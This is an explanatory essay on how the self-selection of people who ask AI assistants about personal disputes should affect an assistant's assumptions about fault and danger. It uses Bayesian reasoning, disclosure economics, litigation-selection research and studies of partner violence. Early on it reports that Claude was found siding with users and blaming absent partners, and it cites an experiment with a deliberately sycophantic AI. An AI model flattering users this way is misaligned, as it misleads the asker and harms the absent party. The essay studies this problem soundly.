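# Who asks an AI for advice, and how that should change what it assumes about them

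## Why people who ask for advice are not a random sample

People bring private troubles as well as office work to AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations, cut the sample to about 639,000 so that no user counted twice, and found that roughly 6 percent of these came from people asking what they should do in their own lives. About 12 percent of those requests for guidance concerned relationships. Someone might write, "My partner says I overreacted. Was I wrong?"

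An assistant asked about a dispute has a one-sided account, meaning a description by one party with the other unheard. It usually has no way to check the facts, and it seldom learns what happened next. A friend would probably know both people, a judge would hear from both, and a counsellor would see the client again and find out how things went. Anthropic's researchers, working from transcripts, could not see how people acted on the advice either. They did find conversations in which Claude sided with the user and blamed the absent person without hearing from them. This is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the evidence supports.

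People can give misleading, one-sided accounts without lying. Stillwell and Baumeister (1997), in *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*, had people read a story while identifying with either its victim or its perpetrator, then retell it. Both groups distorted the story to about the same extent, and more than a control group did, mainly by leaving out facts that did not suit them. Those who identified with the perpetrator left out facts that pointed to severity and responsibility, while those who identified with the victim played down the perpetrator's kinder acts. Retelling can also alter the teller's memory. *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories* reports that people who wrote a slanted letter about a character later misremembered the original story in the direction of the slant. So someone who has already told a sympathetic friend about a quarrel may sincerely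 give the assistant a distorted account of it.

These were stories in a laboratory, not the participants' own quarrels. But if the pattern carries over to real disputes, either party would have written an account that flattered themselves, so such an account does little to show who was in the wrong. The assistant's assumptions before it reads the details then matter a great deal.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

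A prior is the probability that someone assigns to a claim before weighing the details of the case. A base rate is the share of a population for which something is true, whether or not anyone knows it. The obvious way to choose a prior is to use a base rate, but this is difficult because every person belongs to many populations at once.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) shows how much the choice of group for a base rate can matter. A random American alive on 1 January 2000 had about a 0.9 percent chance of dying during the year. For an American who was at least 75, the chance was about 8.2 percent. Both figures are correct base rates, and they differ by a factor of about nine.

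The natural group for an assistant to base its assumptions on is the query population, meaning everyone who sends an assistant a given kind of message in a given setting. These people chose to ask, so they may differ from people in disputes generally, much as Americans over 75 differ from Americans as a whole.

Once the details come in, Bayes' rule says how far they should move the prior. The rule is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

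odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of people who send the message about overreacting did overreact, so the prior odds are 2 to 3. The sender now adds that a friend who was in the room also thought the reaction was too much. If 3 in 10 of the people who overreacted would mention this, and 1 in 10 of those who did not, the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives 6 to 3, or 2 to 1, so the probability that the sender overreacted rises to two in three.

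The weight of a positive test result depends only on the ratio of the rates at which sick and healthy people test positive. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* points out that a positive result carries the same weight whether those rates are 90 and 30 percent or 60 and 20 percent.

Now keep the friend's remark and change the starting point. If only 1 sender in 7 had overreacted, the prior odds would be 1 to 6, the remark would bring them to 3 to 6, and the probability would be one in three. The same message with the same telling detail has gone from "probably" to "probably not", purely because of an assumption about who sends such messages. (There is a further wrinkle. The likelihood ratio may itself vary between populations, since people on one product may have other reasons for quoting their friends than people on another.)

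### Four populations, one inside another

People in disputes make several choices before typing a particular sentence into a particular AI product, and each choice can change the share of the remaining group who are at fault or in danger. A person is at fault if they acted wrongly in the dispute, even if the other party did too. A person is in danger if they are at serious risk of harm from themselves or someone else.

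The effect of each step on who remains depends on the selection ratio, which is how many times more likely one kind of person (say, the party at fault) is to take the step than another (the blameless party). If both are equally likely to take it, the proportion of people at fault stays the same, however few people take the step.

Nobody has a list of all disputes. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), a study in the sociology of law, traces how a dispute comes about. A person notices an injury (naming), holds somebody responsible for it (blaming) and asks them for a remedy (claiming). A dispute exists once the other party refuses all or part of the request. Most injuries drop out early in this process, because the person never sees the experience as harmful, blames nobody, or complains to people close to them instead of the one responsible.

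Even the full population of people in disputes is a selected group. Fault is probably more common among them than in everyday dealings, because a dispute starts when someone objects, and people often object for a reason. Danger could be less common than expected, because someone who is afraid of their partner may never raise the complaint that would start a dispute.

A guilty conscience is a reason to seek advice about a dispute, and someone who feels sure of being right has less need of a second opinion. That would make fault more common among people who ask. But some evidence suggests the opposite. *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict* (1990) had people write about a time when someone angered them and a time when they angered someone else. They tended to describe the offence they gave as a closed, isolated incident, and the offence they took as causing continuing harm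 and grievance. Someone who regards the matter as closed has little to ask about, so the party at fault may be less likely to seek advice.

Fear also leads some people in danger to look for help, but those who have not yet reached the naming step, where they recognise the harm, do not.

The features of a forum affect who brings disputes to it. *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* gives the example of courts, which vindicate one side and blame the other, so people who must go on living or working together seldom choose them. A chatbot is almost the opposite, because it is private and the other person need never find out.

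The privacy of asking an AI could raise both the share of askers who are at fault and the share who are in danger. In a May 2026 poll by Elon University and The Washington Post, reported by Newsday, nearly four in ten of those who used chatbots for emotional and social reasons said they had told AI things they would not tell other people. Those things may well include conduct they are ashamed of or a partner's violence. Anthropic also found users who said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

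Asking an AI takes so little effort that people bring it quarrels nobody would take to a counsellor, which lowers the share of serious cases. People in immediate danger may call the police instead. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), the youngest adults were more likely than older adults to use chatbots for emotional support. A rate measured among marriage counselling clients, for example, would come from an older group.

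The wording of a question and the product where it is asked both affect which disputes reach an AI. Someone who asks "Was I wrong?" admits they may be at fault, while someone who asks "How do I get my partner to apologise?" does not, although both questions could follow the same quarrel. People who ask the first question have doubts, and doubts often have causes, so they may be more likely to have been at fault.

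But several findings in *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict* fit the hypothesis that an angered person first holds back through a series of provocations and then responds to all of them together, while the other party sees only the last one and regards the response as "an unjustified overreaction". If so, the other half of the message, "my partner says I overreacted", is what a patient person would write after running out of patience. A bad-tempered person would write it too, and the hypothesis doesn't include an estimate of how common either case is.

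The AI product itself affects who asks for advice, because people choose whether to come back to it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. The gap between people's wish to ask the AI for advice and their wish to ask close friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. This effect is small, but over many users and months it could change who asks.

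The interviews in *From Content to Strategy* (2026) suggest another reason the sample may be skewed. Participants whom AI had helped in their relationships tended to use it less over time, while most of those who saw little effect still wanted to continue. If this pattern is common, which an interview study cannot establish, people whose troubles have not improved will send a disproportionate share of each day's messages. Regular users may then be more likely than first-time users to be at fault, and also more likely to be in danger. A product that resolves easy quarrels well would receive a larger share of messages about hard ones.

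We can't tell by reasoning alone which influence is stronger at any of these steps. The combined effect could be large in either direction or close to zero.

### Why fault and danger need separate estimates

It would be convenient to have one number for "something is wrong here". Fault and danger behave too differently for that.

Both partners have often acted wrongly, so the probability that the asker was at fault and the probability that the partner was at fault can add up to more than 100 percent. It is therefore a mistake to start at 50 percent on the assumption that only one of them is to blame. Two sensible people who watched the whole quarrel might also disagree about who was at fault. A person's view of fault can change, too, when they talk about the dispute. Felstiner and colleagues describe a disputant who talks to a lawyer and comes away believing that the opponent acted in bad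 faith and was not just mistaken, though nothing about the original event has changed. An assistant's answer could easily have the same effect, which makes it awkward to use the asker's later opinion to check the assistant's first one.

Danger is rare, and some of it is recorded in injuries, emergency calls and hospital admissions, though plenty leaves no record. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an initial estimate that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The estimate is based on what people write, so it misses those who conceal their plans, and it does not cover danger from a violent partner. Still, it suggests odds of about 1 to several hundred for this one kind of danger, whereas the odds of fault in a quarrel might plausibly be near even.

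When a condition is rare, most of the positive results from even a good test can be false. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* describes a test for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, that detects 79 percent of true cases and wrongly flags 20.5 percent of healthy people. If 8.4 percent of those tested have the disorder, about three in four positive results are false. If a test of the same quality were used for a condition that affects 0.15 percent of people, it would flag about 12 of every 10,000 people correctly and more than 2,000 wrongly. The likelihood ratio is a little under 4 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the prior, which is how common the condition is among those tested.

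When judging fault, an assistant can tell a blameless person that they were wrong, or assure a person who was wrong that they were right. Much of the harm from the second mistake falls on the absent partner, and Anthropic warns that reaffirming a one-sided view can create or worsen divides in relationships. When judging danger, an assistant can miss a person at risk, or respond to an ordinary quarrel with a crisis line. Missing someone at risk can lead to a death, while a false alarm does far less harm. But false alarms will be far more common, and a person who feels misjudged may say less the next time, when they could be in real danger.

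A single message can also raise both questions. If the sender who asks about overreacting lives with a frightening partner, a brisk "yes, you were wrong" does harm on both counts, even if the sender did shout. So even a low probability that the sender is in danger can justify a careful question, while the same probability that the sender is at fault would hardly justify raising the matter.

More information about the sender would help. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) notes that a request that looks ordinary on its own may mean something different if the sender showed signs of distress earlier. The company therefore has a model write short safety notes that carry over from one conversation to another, for a limited time and only for serious concerns. Such notes come close to profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate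 or predict things about a particular person. A base rate describes a group, so in principle it doesn't require a file on any individual. It is still unclear whether an assistant's prior should depend on the dispute, the decision to ask, the wording, the product, or all of them, and whether anyone can measure the rates behind it without profiling the people who ask.

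## Theory: how the decision to ask changes the prior

The rate at which people in disputes are at fault could be the wrong prior for a stranger who types "Was I wrong?", because the two people in a dispute may not be equally likely to ask. The correction depends on what kinds of disputes people have and how readily each side asks about them.

### The prior for the person who asks

Take disputes between two people. Let s be the share in which exactly one of them is at fault, b the share in which both are, and n the share in which neither is, so that s + b + n = 1. (Neither is at fault if, say, a message went astray and both people behaved reasonably given what they knew.)

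In disputes where only one party is at fault, let f be the rate at which that party asks and g the rate at which the blameless party asks. In the other disputes, both people are in the same position, so let both ask at the same rate, h.

Now count the askers. A dispute with one party at fault produces, on average, f askers who were at fault and g who were not. A dispute with both at fault produces 2h askers, all of them at fault, and a dispute with neither at fault produces 2h blameless ones. Weight each kind of dispute by its share, then divide the at-fault askers by all the askers:

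P(asker at fault) = (sf + 2bh) / (s(f + g) + 2bh + 2nh)

If everyone asks at the same rate, the rates cancel and the answer is s/2 + b.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers throughout, that s = 0.60, b = 0.25 and n = 0.15. If all parties are equally likely to ask, 55 percent of askers are at fault. For the same disputes, the figure falls to 40 percent if the blameless party is three times as likely to ask as the party at fault (f = 1, g = 3, h = 2), and rises to 70 percent if the party at fault is three times as likely to ask (f = 3, g = 1, h = 2).

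Only the proportions between the rates matter, so 1, 3 and 2 could stand for percentages or for tenths of a percent. An assistant's developer therefore needs to know the selection ratio, f/g, but not how many people keep their quarrels to themselves. The ratio is 1/3 in the second case and 3 in the third.

In all three cases h lies midway between f and g, so the formula simplifies to b + s × r/(1 + r), where r is the selection ratio. For any r, the result stays between b and b + s, which here are 25 and 85 percent. A prior of exactly 50 percent would require the blameless party to be 1.4 times as likely to ask as the other party, and the fact that a quarrel has two sides is no reason to expect that ratio.

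The midway assumption can fail because two people who both behaved badly may have more to ask about than two people who had a misunderstanding. If f and g both stay at 2, but people ask at a rate of 3 when both were at fault and 1 when neither was, then 64 percent of askers are at fault. So a selection ratio of 1 does not guarantee that askers resemble everyone else in a dispute.

The calculation is simpler for danger, because only one person's situation counts. The odds of danger among askers equal the odds among people in disputes multiplied by the selection ratio for danger. With invented figures, if 1 person in 500 is in danger and such people are three times as likely as others to ask, about 3 askers in 500 are in danger. The ratio triples the rate but leaves danger rare, while the same ratio raised the figure for fault from 55 to 70 percent. Shelters and helplines have far larger selection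 ratios, so their rates of danger can't be applied to a chatbot's users.

There is little direct evidence on f and g, but one experiment on confidence is indirectly relevant. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), 200 people planned four events and could ask a generative AI for advice on each. They were more likely to ask when they had less confidence in their own abilities and more in the AI's. If people who have behaved badly feel less sure of themselves afterwards, f should exceed g, but if they feel fine and the wronged partner worries, g should exceed f. The experiment didn't test which of these is more common, and planning an event is very different from fighting with a spouse.

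The participants requested advice 81 percent of the time, though, and a rate that high would limit how unrepresentative the askers could be. Every dispute with one party at fault also has one blameless party, so the two groups are the same size. If 81 percent of the two groups combined asked, the most lopsided split would have everyone in one group asking and 62 percent of the other, a ratio of about 1.6 between their rates. With the illustrative mix of disputes, the prior would then have to lie between 48 and 62 percent. When only 1 person in 100 asks, the ratio could be almost anything. So selection should matter less if asking an AI about quarrels becomes routine.

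### What the account adds

Once the asker has told their side, the AI should update its prior. Suppose that 90 percent of blameless askers and 70 percent of at-fault askers tell a story that favours them. The likelihood ratio of a favourable story for fault is then 70/90, or about 0.78, which lowers the probability that the asker is at fault from 55 percent to about 49 percent.

That shift is small because nearly everyone tells a favourable story. An unfavourable story is much stronger evidence. On the same assumptions, 30 percent of at-fault askers and 10 percent of blameless ones tell one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of fault.

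| Who is likelier to ask | Prior that the asker is at fault | After a favourable account | After an unfavourable account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blameless party, 3 to 1 | 40% | 34% | 67% |
| Equally likely | 55% | 49% | 79% |
| Party at fault, 3 to 1 | 70% | 64% | 88% |

Hearing a favourable account moves the probability by about six points, while changing the assumption about who asks moves it by thirty. An assistant that takes its prior from the wrong group therefore makes a larger error than it avoids by reading the account carefully.

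The percentages for the accounts should also come from people who ask. People who ask whether they were wrong may be franker than people who would never ask, and if the askers who were at fault are even franker, a favourable story would be stronger evidence than it is here.

### What a listener can infer from silence

Unlike a lab test, a person telling a story usually cares what the listener concludes and can choose what to leave out. Economists have worked out what a listener should infer from those omissions.

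*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller of apples in closed boxes. A box can hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Because buyers reason this way, the seller does best to disclose the exact number.

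*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several facts about a product. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything concealed is as bad as it could be, so the salesman reports everything.

If someone described a quarrel by quoting what their partner shouted and leaving out their own words, an assistant that reasoned this way would assume they had said the worst things imaginable.

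The result depends on strong conditions. Grossman's buyers know the seller has counted the apples, and anyone can check the seller's claim afterwards at no cost. Milgrom points out that the buyer in the model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". An assistant can't verify that, and usually can't check the facts the sender does report.

The inference also fails when the teller may not have the missing information. Milgrom suggested modelling a salesman when the buyer cannot confirm which facts he knows, but did not pursue it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied a similar problem: why managers withhold information whose release would not harm the firm's earnings. If a manager might have nothing to report, managers who withhold bad news can be mistaken for those with no news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information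 Endowment of Managers* (1988) also finds that disclosure is only partial when investors cannot tell whether a manager has no information or is withholding bad news.

A sender's silence about provoking their partner is weaker evidence of provocation when fewer senders know whether they did it. Suppose that the sender provoked the partner in half of all quarrels, and that a bystander could have said so. Senders who know they did not provoke the partner say so, and those who know they did leave it out. If all senders know, silence proves provocation. If half don't know, 75 in 100 senders are silent and 50 of those provoked the partner, so silence raises the probability of provocation from one half to two thirds. If nine in ten don't know, it rises only to 53 percent.

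People in quarrels are often in that position, since retelling a slanted version can change the teller's memory. A sender who has come to believe the slanted version has nothing to conceal. The omission still matters, because the missing fact may be true, but it is much weaker evidence about the sender's honesty than the apple seller's silence.

Milgrom's paper also has a version that fits a short message better. The buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the weakest fact reported. Similarly, if someone building a case against a partner lists three complaints, and the third is that he loads the dishwasher badly, there is probably no fourth complaint about violence. The same inference is dangerous when the person is frightened or ashamed, or has not yet recognised violence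 as violence. These people may leave out the gravest fact, so a message that doesn't mention violence is weak evidence that the writer is safe.

Real listeners tend to be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender with private information could disclose or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. An assistant seldom learns how a quarrel really went, so in ordinary use it gets little feedback that might correct misplaced trust.

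The sender's aim also matters. The salesman wants a sale, but a person asking for advice may sincerely want to know whether to apologise, which gives them a reason to include the embarrassing part. Assistants can also ask questions, which the buyers in these models do not do. A question such as "What had you said just before he walked out?" gives a sender who forgot a chance to remember. If the sender avoids a direct question, ignorance becomes a less likely explanation for the gap, and the silence can be interpreted more as it is in the apple example.

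### Which disputes reach a courtroom

The most developed theory of how disputes are selected comes from law and economics. Lawyers and scholars see the cases that go to trial, but most of the others settle or end on a motion. Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) argues that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, and that under certain conditions plaintiffs will tend to win about half of them whatever the law says.

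Klerman and Lee set out the model in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025). Cases are arranged on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. The standard is a point on that line, and the plaintiff wins only the cases to the right of it. Both sides know where the standard is, but each estimates the position of their case with some random error, which follows a bell curve. From that estimate, each side works out a probability that the plaintiff will win.

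The parties go to trial if the plaintiff is more optimistic than the defendant by a wide enough margin:

plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > (cost of trial − cost of settling) / damages at stake

where both costs are the two sides' totals. If a trial would cost the parties $20,000 more than settling and the damages are $100,000, the estimates must differ by more than 20 percentage points.

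Such a gap is more likely near the standard. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly at the standard, and the defendant places it one standard error to the left. The plaintiff puts the chance of winning at 50 percent and the defendant puts it at 16, so they go to trial. If both views move two standard errors to the left, the parties disagree about the facts just as much, but their estimates fall to about 2 percent and 0.1 percent, and they settle. The cases that go to trial are therefore mostly close ones. As the parties' errors shrink, these cases cluster around the standard, about equally on both sides, and the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50 percent.

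This reasoning may not carry over to advice. If it did, people wouldn't ask about quarrels in which they were obviously right or obviously wrong, so the ones they did ask about would be close calls, and 50 percent would be a fair place to start.

The 50 percent result is fragile even in court. Shavell (1996), in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, showed that a simple and widely used model of litigation, in which one side has private knowledge, can produce any win rate. Suppose 100 defendants know whether they would lose at trial, and 60 of them would. The plaintiffs can't tell them apart, so they offer them all the same settlement. The win rate at trial then depends on how many accept. If 50 of the 60 accept and everyone else refuses, plaintiffs win 10 of the 50 trials, or 20 percent. They would have won 60 percent if every case had gone to trial.

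Shavell also proved that any win rate at trial is compatible with any rate at which plaintiffs would have won the settled cases. He concluded that 50 percent is not a central tendency "either in theory or in fact". Using Priest and Klein's kind of model instead does not avoid this result, because Gelbach (2016) showed that a generalised version of it can represent Shavell's.

Waldfogel explains in *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation* that as trials become rarer, honest disagreement pushes the win rate towards one half, while private knowledge pushes it towards 0 or 100 percent, because informed parties go to trial only when they expect to win. Both are plausible among people who ask an AI for advice. Some are honestly unsure, while others know what they did and want a ruling in their favour, perhaps to show the other person.

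Even if selection can produce any rate, the rate among selected cases may still carry information. *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (Klerman and Lee, 2014) argues this for trials, against Priest and Klein's rough conclusion that the rate carries none, because selection is only partial. It finds that, under a wide range of plausible assumptions, plaintiffs win more trials when the law moves far enough in their favour, and that a reasonably sized sample would be enough to detect the change.

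The formula for askers behaves in the same way. If the asking rates stay constant, the share of askers at fault rises when fault in disputes becomes more common, so a change in one reveals a change in the other. But it is hard to know whether the asking rates stayed constant. Lahav and Siegelman (2019), in *The Curious Incident of the Falling Win Rate*, tried to explain why plaintiffs in American federal courts had come to win less often over ten years. A shift towards types of case that plaintiffs tend to lose accounted for perhaps 60 percent of the fall. They could not explain the rest, and they acknowledge that data on outcomes and case numbers cannot settle the causes. Similarly, a developer who saw at-fault askers become more common after a redesign could not tell from that alone whether fault had become more common or the asking rates had changed.

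### What the court records show

*The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (Waldfogel, 1995) is the main test of the 50 percent prediction. It compares trial rates with win rates across types of case and judges. In Klerman and Lee's summary, plaintiffs won very close to half of trials where only about a tenth of cases were tried, but their win rate was far from half where trials were common. This fits the model, since a low trial rate suggests that the parties predict outcomes well.

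Most studies check only whether plaintiffs win half of all trials, and nearly all find that they don't. Klerman and Lee point out that this is a weak test, because the theory predicts half only when both sides have equal stakes and almost every case settles. A better estimate is that about two thirds of American cases settle. Priest and Klein put the figure at 99 percent because only 1 percent of cases reached trial, but judges dispose of many cases on motions. Waldfogel inferred that the stakes are often unequal, with plaintiffs having more to lose in contract and property cases and defendants having more to lose in injury cases. So the theory's conditions seldom hold, even in the courts for which Priest and Klein devised it.

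The evidence that selection happens at all is much better. Studdert and Mello had experts review the files of medical malpractice claims, both settled and tried. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10 percent went to trial, compared with 23 percent of those that did not. In this report's terms, the selection ratio for error is 10/23, or about 0.43. If half of all claims involved an error, only 30 percent of the tried ones would.

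Selection can also send the stronger claims to trial, the reverse of the pattern in modern malpractice disputes. In early thirteenth-century England, people could settle private criminal prosecutions until judges began to ignore the settlements and put those cases to juries too. The change caught the parties by surprise for a while, so Klerman could use verdicts from that period to compare settled and unsettled cases. Juries found 82 percent of defendants guilty in the cases that had not settled and 37 percent in those that had.

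*Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) found that settlements and trial awards in New York had very similar distributions and nearly the same average, and suggested that selection effects there may be small or nonexistent. Malpractice claims, medieval prosecutions and New York lawsuits thus support three different conclusions about the direction of selection. This is a reason to doubt claims based on theory alone about which way selection runs for chatbot users.

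### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

Priest and Klein's result depends on the gap between two people's estimates, because a trial happens when they fail to agree. Someone deciding whether to ask an AI has only their own estimate, so there is no such gap.

The closest equivalent would be a person who asks when they feel about 50 percent sure that they were wrong. If people judged their own conduct accurately, half of these askers would be at fault. But if people tend to go easy on themselves, someone who feels half guilty has probably done worse than they think, and more than half would be at fault. On the other hand, someone who has been told for years that everything is their fault could feel half guilty after doing nothing wrong. The overall share at fault depends on how many askers of each kind there are, which can't be worked out from the court model.

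Trials are also expensive, which is much of the reason some disputes never reach a judge. Asking a chatbot is inexpensive, so obvious cases that would never go to trial can still reach an assistant. Both partners can also ask separately about the same quarrel, so one dispute may appear twice among the queries, with opposite stories.

Courts also produce verdicts, so Waldfogel could count wins decided by a judge or jury that had heard both sides. An assistant's own judgment can't substitute for those verdicts, because it is based on one side's account and is what the prior is supposed to improve.

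One idea that does carry over from the litigation literature is that people differ in how readily they sue. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* assumes in its model that individuals vary more in this than companies do, and reports that individual plaintiffs go to trial more often and win less often. Similarly, another question from someone who takes every disagreement to a chatbot reveals little, but a question from someone who has never asked before may mean that something serious has happened. To tell the two apart, an assistant would need a record of each person's earlier questions, and it would then be starting to profile individuals rather than relying on a population rate.

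### Heckman's selection model

Sometimes the only available rate comes from a different group, such as people who answered a survey about their quarrels. In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman developed the standard method for relating a selected group to the wider one. He worked on problems such as estimating what women would earn when wages are known only for women who have jobs.

The model has two equations. One predicts the outcome, such as how badly a person behaved on some scale. The other predicts whether the person enters the sample, here by asking an AI. Each contains a hidden part that the researcher's data don't capture. If the two hidden parts are correlated, perhaps because guilt drives people to ask, then askers differ from non-askers even when they look identical on paper:

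average among askers = average among everyone who looks the same + ρ × σ × λ

Here ρ is the correlation between the hidden parts, σ is the spread of the hidden part of the outcome, and λ measures how unusual a person has to be to ask. λ is about 2.1 when 5 percent of people ask, about 0.8 when half do, and about 0.33 when 81 percent do, so selection fades as asking becomes routine.

To estimate ρ convincingly, researchers need something that changes whether people ask without changing how they behaved. A chatbot outage might do. People who quarrelled that evening were presumably no better or worse than people who quarrelled the night before, but fewer of them could ask. The researchers would also need to survey people who had quarrels and never asked, because a company's chat logs contain only the ones who did. (For a plain yes-or-no measure of fault there is a variant of the model, with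 the same requirements.)

If no such event is available, it may be more honest to give a range. *Multilevel Selection in Litigation Data* (Helland and Yoon, 2018) gives a way to bound results when cases have passed through several layers of selection, as a quarrel does before it becomes a message to an assistant. The range of 25 to 85 percent derived earlier is a crude bound of this sort. It is wide, but it rules out treating all askers as guilty or all as innocent.

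A developer who only wants the rate among their assistant's own users can skip Heckman's correction if they can estimate that rate directly. The correction matters when someone applies one group's rate to another group.

### Berkson's paradox

Selection can also create a link between two unrelated things. The statistician Joseph Berkson described this effect in 1946. Two unrelated diseases can appear linked among hospital patients because either one is a reason to be admitted.

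Fault and fear could become linked among askers in the same way. In an invented example of 2,000 people in disputes, half were at fault and a tenth are afraid of their partner. If fear and fault are unrelated, 100 people are both afraid and at fault, 100 are only afraid, 900 are only at fault and 900 are neither. Guilt and fear are both reasons to seek advice, so in this example 20 percent of people with at least one of these reasons ask, compared with 5 percent of those with neither.

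The askers are then 20 people who are afraid and at fault, 20 who are only afraid, 180 who are only at fault and 45 who are neither. Half of the frightened askers are at fault, compared with 80 percent of the rest (180 of 225). Fear now looks like a sign of innocence, although it was unrelated to fault in the full group of 2,000.

The link between fear and fault is real among people who ask, and an assistant could use it. If a sender shows clear signs of being frightened, the assistant should lower the probability that they were at fault from about 75 percent, the figure for all askers, to 50 percent. But the link is specific to that product and its asking rates. A researcher who found it in chat logs and concluded that frightened people are usually blameless would be wrong about people in general, and a developer who applied it to a product with different users could be wrong about them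 too. The link also shouldn't change how the assistant responds to the fear itself, since the 20 frightened askers who were at fault may be in as much danger as the 20 who were not.

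## Case records from shelters, courts and helplines

Studies of violence between partners show how much people can differ depending on how they were reached. *Understanding the profile and needs of abused men* (Hine, Wallace and Bates, 2021) reports that in American household surveys in 1975 and 1985, about 12 percent of men and 11.6 percent of women had been violent to their partners. But shelters, police and emergency rooms dealt mostly with women hurt by men. The sociologist Michael Johnson argued in *Patriarchal Terrorism and Common Couple Violence* (1995) that both findings could be accurate, because surveys and agencies reach different couples.

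### Johnson's four types

Johnson's typology classifies violence between partners more by control, meaning a general pattern of behavior such as threats, isolation and surveillance, than by the severity of the violence. In intimate terrorism, one partner is violent and highly controlling and the other is not controlling. If the other partner fights back, Johnson calls that violent resistance. In situational couple violence, an argument escalates and one or both partners become violent, but neither controls the other's life. In mutual violent control, which Johnson thought rare, both partners are violent and controlling.

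A slap can belong to any of the four categories. When someone tells an AI assistant "she slapped me", how much danger they are in depends largely on the rest of the relationship.

Johnson thinks that surveys underrepresent intimate terrorism and agencies overrepresent it. A woman whose husband monitors her calls has good reason not to answer a stranger's questions about violence, and the husband doesn't want to incriminate himself. Johnson estimated that about 40 percent of people refused to take part in the big surveys, compared with the 18 percent usually reported. Suppose, with invented figures, that intimate terrorism makes up 10 percent of violent relationships among people who answer and 40 percent among those who refuse. If 18 percent refuse, the true share is about 15 percent, and if 40 percent refuse, it is 22 percent. Agencies see few of the couples whose arguments occasionally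 turn violent, because those couples seldom need a shelter or a court order.

In *Conflict and Control* (2006), Johnson tested this with interviews that the psychologist Irene Frieze had conducted in the 1970s with 274 women in Pennsylvania. Some of the women came from shelters, some from courts and others from a survey of the general population, so Johnson could compare the routes within one study. He scored husbands and wives on seven control tactics: threats, economic control, privilege and punishment, using the children, isolation, emotional abuse and sexual control. A cluster analysis, which groups people with similar scores, then separated high controllers from low ones. The violent husbands divided up as follows:

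| Where the wife came from | Violent husbands | Intimate terrorism | Situational couple violence | Other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 37 | 11% | 89% | 0% |
| Court | 34 | 68% | 29% | 3% |
| Shelter | 43 | 79% | 19% | 2% |

These percentages give a rough selection ratio. The survey group had 4 intimate terrorists to 33 husbands in situational violence, and the shelter group had 34 to 8. Dividing the shelter odds by the survey odds suggests that a woman facing intimate terrorism was about 35 times as likely to reach a shelter as a woman facing situational violence. For the courts, the ratio is about 19. Both ratios are far higher than any in the litigation studies.

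The ratio of 35 is uncertain, though. If two of the 33 husbands had been classified the other way, it would drop to 22. And if terrorised women avoid surveys, as Johnson believes, the survey group understates intimate terrorism and the true ratio is even smaller.

The data have other problems. The interviews were already about thirty years old when Johnson reanalysed them. Only wives took part, so all the information about husbands comes from their wives. Some of the control scales had very low reliability, meaning that their items were too weakly correlated to measure one thing. That could easily put people near the boundary in the wrong group, but it seems less likely to have produced a gap as wide as 11 percent against 79.

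### Tests that disagree

Johnson classed 97 percent of the intimate terrorists in Frieze's interviews as husbands. By contrast, *An Empirical Test of Johnson's Typology of Intimate Partner Violence* (2019) studied two samples of men, one from the general population and one of male victims. In these samples, women were the main perpetrators of intimate terrorism, while the men mostly used violent resistance. Mutual violent control was as common as intimate terrorism in the population sample, which casts doubt on the claim that mutual control is rare.

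Johnson relied on wives' accounts and found controlling husbands, while a study of men's accounts found controlling wives. This difference must come partly from who was in each sample, but it may also come from hearing only one partner. Both studies found that situational violence was more common in the general population than among people identified as victims.

A larger study went against Johnson's expectations for agencies. In *Investigating Violence and Control Dyadically in a Help-Seeking Sample from Mozambique*, Graham-Kevan, Zacarias and Soares (2012) studied 1,442 women who came to a hospital's forensic service in Maputo because a partner had abused them. The researchers predicted that intimate terrorism by men would be the most common type. In about 45 percent of the relationships they could classify, neither partner had used physical violence in the past year. Among the 741 violent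 relationships, 56 percent were situational, 28 percent involved a male intimate terrorist, 11 percent were mutual violent control and 5 percent involved a female intimate terrorist.

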